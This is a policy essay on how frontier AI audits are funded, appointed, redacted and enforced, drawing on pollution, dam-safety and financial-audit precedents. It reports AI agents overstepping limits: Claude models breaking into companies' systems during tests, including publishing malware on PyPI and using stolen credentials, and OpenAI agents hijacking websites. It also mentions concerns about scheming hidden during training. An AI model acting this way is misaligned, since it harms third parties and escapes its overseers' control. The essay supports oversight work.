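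A publication deadline stops a company from holding a report until people lose interest. Meta published its summary more than a year after Foley Hoag finished its research, and no rule obliged it to publish even then. The EU's three-month deadline starts only when the company receives the audit report, so a company could delay publication indefinitely by disputing drafts if the law did not also require an audit every year. Even with these rules, information can be out of date when it is published. Albert noted that most of the risk assessments published in late 2024 described a period that had ended in August 2023.

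An expiry date on each redaction would be more novel, and it would suit some secrets much better than others. The reason for secrecy ends once a company fixes a security flaw or launches the product it was hiding, but revealing the identity of someone who criticised a government may stay dangerous for decades. Meta could have renewed its security claim, but it would have had to defend the claim again for each passage, instead of announcing once that it would release nothing more.

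All three remedies let the company decide what counts as a secret, at least at first. An outside arbiter could overrule it, and the Commission can in principle do this by treating an improper redaction as a breach. The dispute over X's first risk assessment shows that this power may have little effect in practice. A journalist asked the Commission for the document in September 2023. The Commission refused, X later published a redacted version, and the journalist objected to the redactions. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recommended that the Commission examine the document itself, including the redacted parts, and release as much as it could.

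The Commission declined. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) reports its reasons: it had not contested X's redactions, it could not possibly assess whether the document contained commercially sensitive information, and judging such material might provoke legal challenges from the company. This sits awkwardly with the Commission's own guidance, which tells companies to prove that each redaction is justified. But the journalist had made the request under the EU's general law on access to documents, and the Commission was also protecting an open investigation of X.

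In May 2026, more than two and a half years after the journalist's request, the Ombudsman closed the case with a finding of maladministration. The finding does not force the Commission to release anything. The arbitration that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits would therefore need a deadline, a binding result, and an arbitrator who has agreed in advance to read the disputed text.

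## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An arbitrator who can reverse a company's redactions still can't restore material that the auditor left out. Promontory dropped its Dubai timelines before Standard Chartered could object to them, so no rule about comments or redactions would have brought them back. If auditors often leave material out to please the client that hires them, much of the damage happens before there is a draft to dispute.

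To measure this, a researcher has to know what an honest report would have contained. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found this out for factories in India by measuring the pollution again.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly pollution audit to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, takes readings and sends the report to the plant and the regulator.

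The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when an honest one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two heavily polluted regions. They randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

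1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

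Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. In a narrow band just below the limit were 73% of the auditors' readings, but only 19% of the re-checks. The auditors seem to have invented passing figures and avoided any that looked suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed a plant complying.

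The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. So the improvement did not come from recruiting auditors who were more honest. Some false reporting remained, as auditors under the new rules put 39% of their particle readings in the narrow band, while only 14% of the re-checks fell there.

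Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

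The experiment tested the four changes together, so its results cannot show how much each one contributed. The bonus for accuracy may have had an effect of its own, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checks can take a bribe, and an auditor whom the plant still chooses can profit from a reputation for leniency even if somebody re-checks a few readings. The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that pooled payment by itself makes auditors honest.

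The 29% figure is also weak evidence of how often AI auditors mislead anyone. A Gujarat auditor could invent a number for a few hundred dollars and move on, whereas METR publishes long reports under its own name. The experiment is better evidence about what can be fixed. A second laboratory could repeat a pollution reading within days. An AI auditor's test results can often be repeated in the same way, but not its judgement that a company's evidence is "inadequate".

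### The dam at Brumadinho

In September 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, declared that a dam near the town of Brumadinho was stable. The dam held back waste from an iron ore mine owned by Vale. Vale had hired the certifier and needed the declaration to keep the mine running. Four months later the dam collapsed and killed 270 people.

Emails that Brazilian investigators obtained after the collapse show that the certifier's engineers had doubts about certifying the dam. In May 2018 one of them wrote that the dam would probably fail a stability analysis and that, strictly speaking, the firm could not sign. The engineer expected Vale to corner them and ask whether they would sign anyway. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* summarises the allegation that the certifiers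 then adopted a new and faulty calculation method that let them declare the dam safe.

Brazilian prosecutors also say that another consultancy, Potamos, had refused to accept a similarly thin safety margin, and that Vale replaced it. If so, TÜV SÜD's engineers knew that a firm could be replaced for refusing. Vale would not have needed to edit the declaration, and even a complete log of its comments on drafts might have been empty.

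TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. Its lawyers told a Munich court in 2021 that drilling and blasting that day had probably brought the dam down, and that Vale was responsible for both, as AP (2021) reported. The drilling claim has some support. A study for Brazilian prosecutors found that drilling could have triggered the collapse, although experts hired by Vale had blamed slow deformation inside the dam and heavy rain. But knowing the trigger doesn't settle whether the certifier should have signed, because a stability declaration is supposed to mean that a dam can withstand some disturbance.

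None of the main cases involving TÜV SÜD had produced a verdict by the end of May 2026:

- In Brazil, criminal hearings began in February 2026 against 17 defendants and are due to run into 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vale and TÜV SÜD criminal trial hearings over Brumadinho dam collapse* (2026). They include employees of both companies, as ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) reports.
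- In Munich, about 1,400 claimants want roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD, according to their lawyers in Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026). After three days of hearings in May, the court was still to hear witnesses and more technical evidence (the same lawyers' *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026)).
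- Munich prosecutors said in May that they expected to finish their own criminal investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

Fear of losing its reputation probably does restrain an auditor when the truth is likely to come out soon. When a dam might stand for another decade, that fear is weaker than the pressure from a client who wants an answer this week. TÜV SÜD had a very good name to lose, and the emails suggest that its engineers understood the problem months in advance. The case counts against an argument often made by people who trust auditors to police themselves, that a well-known firm would not risk its name for one client.

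### How financial auditing kept the client's money

Financial auditors also work for the companies they audit. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost both fees if one of its auditors upset Enron's managers. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors, but it banned improper influence on auditors and tried to reduce companies' power over them in four other ways.

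**Appointment by the board.** A committee of independent directors now appoints, pays and oversees the auditor of a listed company, which managers often did before. There is some evidence that this helps. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) found that companies with more independent committees were less likely to dismiss an auditor who had just warned that the company might not survive. Better-run companies may have both more independent committees and more tolerance for bad news, so the committees might not explain the whole difference.

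**Bans on other services.** An auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial software or run its internal audit. Tax advice is still allowed if the client's audit committee approves it. The evidence for this rule is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no consistent link between fees for software design or internal audit and later corrections to a company's accounts. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had to correct their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditor knew the business better. The ban may still be worth having because it makes auditors look more independent.

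**Partner rotation.** The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the SEC supported making the whole firm rotate, which Congress did not adopt. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used Chinese records to show that auditors corrected clients' draft accounts more often in a partner's final year before rotation and in the successor's first year. Partners seem to be more careful when a colleague is about to review their work. Gujarat already made whole firms rotate every three years, and its auditors still filed false readings, so rotation doesn't achieve much if the next auditor also wants to please the client.

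The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the SEC oversees, inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. A levy paid mostly by listed companies funds the board, so no single audited company can cut the board's budget.

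The best evidence about inspection comes from a diplomatic dispute in which some governments, including China's, refused to let PCAOB inspectors examine local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors in countries that admitted the inspectors were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Because governments decided whether to admit inspectors, the difference is less likely to come from better auditors volunteering for inspection.

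Audit firms take inspection seriously and may try to prepare for it, so an inspector has to choose its targets unpredictably and keep the choice secret, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because senior staff had used leaked lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and had revised paperwork before the inspectors arrived. Former PCAOB employees had brought KPMG some of the information.

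### How AI auditors pay their way

METR refuses fees, which goes further than anything Congress required of accountants. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, so an auditor can raise enough money without fees, at least while donors are this interested in AI.

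The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a similar policy. It takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but it accepts free credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded AVERI to promote independent audits, Kahn reported in January in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

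Commercial assessors depend on fees from clients, and some nonprofits charge as well. FAR.AI, which tested GPT-5's safeguards, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges because it does not want to subsidise private companies. This is fair, since when donors pay to test a very rich company's product, the company gets a useful service for free, and the donors could have funded work that no company would buy. FAR.AI says that it has strict independence safeguards, but a client can still choose another assessor.

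Disclosure helps outsiders judge such relationships only if it comes in time. Epoch AI, a research institute, created a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Their agreement prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced a high score on the test in December 2024. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists its work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

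Client payment also affects which questions get investigated. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine how a model develops during training, because scheming might appear partway through and be hidden by the end. MINT Research reports that Apollo doubts it could sell this work to developers as help with debugging. A developer already looks for faults that make its product worse, and its own engineers know the system best. It has the least reason to pay for a search for other faults, which is where outsiders are most needed.

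METR also receives free credits from developers, sometimes in large amounts. It used about $400,000 worth in its investigation of OpenAI's agents (METR, 2026). In August, METR (2026) disclosed that a thief had stolen one of its access keys and spent about $600,000 worth of free credits from a developer over three weeks, which METR did not notice at the time. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several companies also let METR use their models for research when no evaluation is under way.

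A financial auditor would find it hard to accept a gift of this size. An auditor that takes $400,000 in credits instead of cash is better protected, since it can't pay salaries or bonuses in credits. But it has still received something it would otherwise have had to buy from the company it was investigating. METR could probably have bought the credits for the OpenAI investigation, which come to less than 1% of the $71 million. Paying the ordinary price would remove an obvious objection. The bill for a year of research would be much larger, which is a reason for a donor or a common fund to cover it.

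### Dependence without a fee

Only OpenAI could give METR a desk at its offices or the transcripts of an unreleased model, and METR could not have bought these or got them from another client. In this respect, an AI auditor that takes no fee can be more dependent on the company it audits than a paid accountant is. An accounting firm that loses one client has hundreds more, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and an auditor that specialises in those models needs most of these companies to keep cooperating with it.

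Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lose them future access. A company can exert this pressure without making a threat. It can answer more slowly, lower the auditor's query limit, or not invite the auditor back, and each of these could have an innocent explanation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* concluded that METR's access to future incidents was "entirely dependent on OpenAI's goodwill".

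This kind of dependence has already affected the design of an audit. METR says its need for good relationships influenced its Frontier Risk Report project, and gives as an example the silent exit it offered the four companies in the report.

How companies have treated METR since then is more encouraging. In May 2026 METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report on automated research inadequate. By November it had published a review of the same section in Anthropic's next risk report. In the autumn, after the August investigation, OpenAI let in a METR employee to attack its software for monitoring agents, and METR announced that the team had found several new weaknesses. So companies do invite back an auditor that criticises them in public, at least when the criticism is like METR's.

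Outsiders can see only the criticisms METR was willing to publish, and METR has not yet told either company just before a launch that its model was too dangerous to release. Both companies also benefit from having a credible critic. Even if METR's fear of losing access is exaggerated, it can make METR more cautious than necessary.

Better technology for access doesn't remove a company's control over whether it is audited and who sees the results. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside specially protected hardware. Google could not read AVERI's questions, and AVERI could not copy Google's model. This is a real gain because it prevents a company from training its model on the test. But Google still chose to take part, AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report, and the public learned how the method worked but not how the model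 scored.

### Pools, assigned auditors and an auditor of auditors

Paying auditors from a pooled fund breaks the link between one company's payment and one auditor's verdict. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money, including an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and payments from businesses that use AI in risky settings. The sums are small for this industry. They estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so twenty a year could cost less than METR recently raised from donors.

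Deciding who should control the pool is harder. If the companies' own trade body hands out the money, auditors may try to please the whole industry, which could be worse than trying to please one client. A regulator or an independent board would be safer. A pool would do little for an auditor like METR, which already has other funding. It would help most with commercial firms, though it could also buy the credits that METR and AVERI now accept as gifts.

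Insurers could pay instead. They lose money if an auditor understates a risk, so they have a reason to want problems reported. According to The Decoder, Brundage expects insurers to be important and has suggested that they could require an independent evaluation before writing a policy. But an insurer cares about the losses it has agreed to cover. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer has no reason to distinguish between a $1 billion accident and a catastrophe. It also has no particular reason to publish what its auditor found.

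Brundage has also raised the idea that "auditees can pay but not select". This would address the weakness that the Potamos case exposed in Brazil, if the prosecutors are right, because a company that can't choose its auditor can't replace one that refuses to sign. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly, so there were few existing examples to copy.

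Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because dozens of firms could take the same readings. Very few organisations can investigate what an AI agent did inside a company's network, and a biology specialist could not do that work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field has perhaps a few hundred full-time staff, including those in government. For some audits, a random draw would have only one candidate. It would be more realistic for an outside body to choose a qualified auditor with no conflict of interest and appoint it for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as AI auditors certainly do. A fixed term would also protect an auditor from losing its second year of work because of what it wrote in the first.

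Companies could reasonably object that an assigned auditor might have just finished work at a competitor, and that they would have to show it secrets without having chosen to trust it. The body that assigns auditors could let a company reject one candidate for a stated reason, but unlimited rejections would soon let the company choose its auditor again.

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would resemble the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit whose standards need final government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This proposal has the best evidence, since re-checks were part of the package that worked in Gujarat and inspection seems to have improved financial audits. It would also fill a gap left by publishing a log of the company's comments, because an inspector who reads an auditor's notes and early drafts might find a chart like Promontory's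 Dubai timelines.

An inspector could start by picking one audit in five, without warning, and repeating its tests on the same version of the model. For an investigation like METR's, it could check whether it would have described a sample of the transcripts in the same way. Judgements would be harder to re-check, but the inspector could at least ask a second team to grade the same evidence before seeing the first team's grade. If the first team is consistently more lenient towards companies that invite it back, the pattern should show up after enough audits.

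But the inspector would also need the evidence, and the company holds most of it. METR read OpenAI's transcripts largely on OpenAI's premises. Unless the contract requires the company to keep such transcripts and let an inspector read them there, the inspector can check only what the auditor was able to take away. The inspector would also have to avoid punishing auditors for honest disagreement, or they would learn to report whatever they expect the inspector to conclude.

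None of these arrangements gives the auditor a right to audit the company. A company that volunteers for an audit can still refuse pooled funding, an auditor named by an outside body, or an inspector's check of the result.

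## Would stricter terms end voluntary access?

The most practical argument for letting companies approve audit reports is that they would otherwise refuse all audits. A company that dislikes an auditor's terms can decline the audit, and the public may learn more from a slightly softened report than from none.

Outsiders can rarely test this argument, because they see the audits companies agreed to but not the offers they turned down. Some of the bargaining became public in October 2026, when Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies worried that findings would reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working inside their offices could take what they learned to a rival.

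One of Reuters' sources said the companies were discussing having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and stopping anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Engineers may be less frank about their managers with a colleague in the room, and the field has few evaluators to spare. But both precautions address the worry that an evaluator will pass secrets to a competitor. A right to approve the report doesn't, because an evaluator could pass on secrets without putting them in the report.

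By then, four companies had already accepted a report they could not veto, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Their acceptance does not clearly refute the practical argument, because METR had offered to let them withdraw without publicity.

### Silent exits

Each company in METR's pilot could withdraw for any reason until it approved the release of some of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public that it had withdrawn. METR wrote each company's private report before asking for that approval, so a company could presumably read METR's conclusions about it and then withdraw.

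This gave each company close to a veto over what the public learned about it, but not over what METR wrote about anyone else.

Suppose an auditor scores five companies' risk from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most dangerous. The scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, which average 3.8. The company that scored 9 then withdraws without the public knowing, and the auditor publishes the other four scores, which average 2.5. Every published score is correct, but the industry's average risk looks about a third lower than it is. Readers will also believe that no company scored worse than 4, which is probably the more serious mistake, since one careless company may be enough to cause a disaster.

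The company with the 4 now has the worst published score, so it has a reason to leave too. If it does, the average falls to 2. The departures will stop at some point because some companies want credit for taking part, but nothing in the terms of the audit prevents them.

Letting companies leave silently is also unfair to the companies that stay. A reader who knows that companies can leave unseen should suspect that a bad score is missing even when nobody has left, and the auditor can't reassure that reader without giving up the secrecy it promised.

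Now suppose the auditor announces that five companies started and one withdrew. The published average is still 2.5, but readers can work out that the average for all five lies between 2.2 (if the missing score is 1) and 4 (if it is 10). Readers should guess towards the top of that range, because a company with a good score has little reason to leave. The company with the 4 now does better by staying, because readers would probably assume its score was worse than 4 if it left.

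Some companies withdraw from an audit for innocent reasons, such as a security problem or a shortage of staff. The auditor could therefore publish the company's explanation and the stage at which the company withdrew, since withdrawing before the auditor has any results is much less suspicious than withdrawing soon after reading them.

If the auditor announces exits, a company that knows its safeguards are weak may never join. The auditor could publish a list of the companies it invited, but readers would learn less from a refusal at the start than from a withdrawal at the end. METR may have been right that a first attempt needed the offer. The offer would be harder to justify for a second round, now that the four companies have seen what such a report looks like.

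METR's main conclusion was that agents at the participating companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments, but that these would not be highly robust. The first finding would still be true if a fifth company had dropped out, whatever that company was hiding. Readers can extend the second to the whole industry only by assuming that no company with stronger agents or weaker security had dropped out.

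### The September agreement between Anthropic and METR

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems while being tested for hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

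On August 31, five days after METR published its investigation of OpenAI's agents, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review. The two had signed an agreement by September 9. Anthropic says it gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides must agree to any extension, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

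Anthropic's terms are much less restrictive than OpenAI's were on time and scope, the two limits that critics of the OpenAI investigation objected to most. But they still cover only a defined set of incidents. The incidents METR agreed to investigate do not include one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess that incident itself.

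The agreement led Anthropic to a fourth incident, from January, before METR had reported anything. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search had missed, and found the incident there. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A company deciding whether to admit an auditor might reasonably count this as a benefit, since Anthropic would rather find the incident itself than have METR or a journalist find it.

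Anthropic also published its own analysis before METR's. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now thinks they were biased towards reading the evidence as signs of a simulation, and that Mythos 5 behaved recklessly. Readers will be able to compare METR's findings with a position Anthropic took first, which they could not do with OpenAI because it had read METR's drafts before publishing its own account.

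Anthropic's summary of the agreement covers access and time, but not who may redact or approve METR's report. METR's list of updates, which runs to November 5, has no entry for the agreement.

If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. On December 5 METR's home page featured its investigation of OpenAI's agents but no report on the Anthropic incidents. METR does not list all its work there, so this is weak evidence that no report exists. The two sides may also have extended the agreement. The September terms show what Anthropic was willing to promise, but it isn't yet clear what the company will let METR publish.

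### From approval to redaction

METR also had other work under way at Anthropic. On October 15, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material.

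This is close to the middle view, and Anthropic accepted it while widening METR's access. The practical argument for a veto was therefore wrong in at least this case.

Anthropic offers these terms only to some evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the third, which adds the employee-like access. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluation firms while they learn how its models operate and the two sides build a working relationship.

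A trial period is understandable, since Anthropic can't know in advance how carefully a new firm handles secrets. But Anthropic also decides when the trial ends, so a firm that hopes for promotion to the second tier has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings in the first, when Anthropic could block them. If promotion depended on a security record that an outsider could check, such as a year without a leak, the firm would have less reason to please Anthropic.

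SecureBio is in the first tier, although it is not a newcomer and its own terms bar developers from using redactions to hide unfavourable findings. A company with an approval right doesn't need to redact a finding, because it can block the whole report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after SecureBio reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. SecureBio's own terms are unusually firm, but for now it seems to have accepted weaker ones to gain access, which somewhat supports the practical argument.

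METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, was the first large test of redaction without a veto. METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

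In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

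Anthropic redacted much of the evidence supporting the first report, though it did not block either conclusion. METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When Anthropic still held a veto, it had made no redactions to METR's review of the company's February report on automated research.

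Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

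That is a serious reason, but it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Readers can still learn METR's conclusion and that most of the best evidence is missing. That is less than they would learn from a full report, but much more than if the report had been vetoed. The redaction may also be heavier simply because the access was deeper, since an auditor who spends 11 weeks with unreleased models learns more secrets than one who reviews a document.

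The contract for this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The October terms for METR's embedded team are stricter, allowing only narrowly defined redactions, but METR has yet to publish a report that tests them.

### Was it public pressure?

Anthropic's Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by October 8.

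Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Neither reply rules out company control over some evaluators or some passages.

There was plenty of pressure in those weeks. More than 200 researchers signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on minimum conditions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agency had revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI had chosen not to disclose. METR published its own proposals for access on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement.

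The timing suggests that pressure helped, since Anthropic moved towards keeping its public promise while many people were watching to see if it would. But its position had begun to shift before Reuters reported on the talks, so the story can't have started the change. The companies may also have opened with a demand they did not expect to win, as is usual in bargaining. And McCandlish says Anthropic's project to let METR study its research began earlier in the year, so it did not depend on the September debate.

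OpenAI went less far. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had matched Anthropic's promise of employee-level access, but the agreements OpenAI signed in November give assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The newsletter thezvi calls this a step back from Altman's pledge, and points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House commitment without mentioning the pledge.

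Neither company ended access when evaluators asked for more freedom to publish. But both had publicly promised independent evaluation, and the requests came during a few months of exceptional scrutiny, after the companies' own models had broken into other people's computers. A company that had made no such promise, or these same companies under less scrutiny, might well refuse.

### The White House accord

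The commitment OpenAI cited is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed on September 29, 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". In practice, a company that breaks it does not risk a fine, only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

On December 3 the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

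The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls that the auditors might examine are due. A company could therefore sign a contract in December whose scope fits the standards badly, and then be reluctant to renegotiate it. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor who understands frontier AI, so some companies will probably choose one they already know.

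The accord does not say how the reviews should work, as Reuters notes. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring METR on Anthropic's October terms. The accord would also allow the company to hire a consultancy that needs permission to publish, or one that reports only to management.

Some people who comment on these reviews would also profit from them. Marc Warner told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. That is true, but Warner runs Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced the choice, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Faculty would gain from a rule that companies must hire auditors, whether or not the rule also protected what auditors write. Rumman Chowdhury, who warned that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a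 cost", runs Humane Intelligence, which also works on AI evaluation. Her warning is more credible because it is bad publicity for her own field.

### What the law requires

Illinois goes further than the accord. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies decide whether to use outside evaluators. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved when it releases a new frontier model. It may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those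 concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These redaction rules are a useful model, but they apply only to the company's own documents, and the law sets no rules for an auditor's drafts.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require an annual audit either.

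The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a convenient way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after a reasonable search. They give the EU's AI Office the evaluators' available reports, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The code expects evaluators to keep control over publishing their findings, which is the closest any of these texts comes to a rule on editorial independence. But confidentiality terms like those in OpenAI's published contract excerpts could take that control away. The public is entitled at most to a summary of the company's own report, with sensitive commercial information removed.

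### Bargaining under a legal duty

The practical argument against strict terms is that companies could respond by refusing every auditor. A legal duty to be audited removes that option. It also prevents a company from quietly dropping out, because if the law requires five companies to publish an audit and only four do, readers will notice.

The company can still bargain over scope. Suppose the company with the 9 in the invented example has to be audited but may choose which systems the auditor examines. It picks its safest product and scores 4. The five published scores now average 2.8 instead of 3.8. This error would be harder to spot than a silent exit, because no company is missing from the list.

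A company can bargain over the auditor too. Gujarat's factories were legally required to be audited, but they still hired auditors who filed false readings. X was also under a legal duty to be audited, and it replaced FTI Consulting with a firm that withheld some of its conclusions. A law that requires an audit but lets the company choose the auditor and the questions would mostly move the negotiation to an earlier stage, where outsiders see less of it.

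Even so, if companies had to admit an investigator after every serious incident, METR would have much less reason to hold back to protect future investigations. It could still lose the work to a more lenient competitor, and only a rule about who appoints the auditor would address that.

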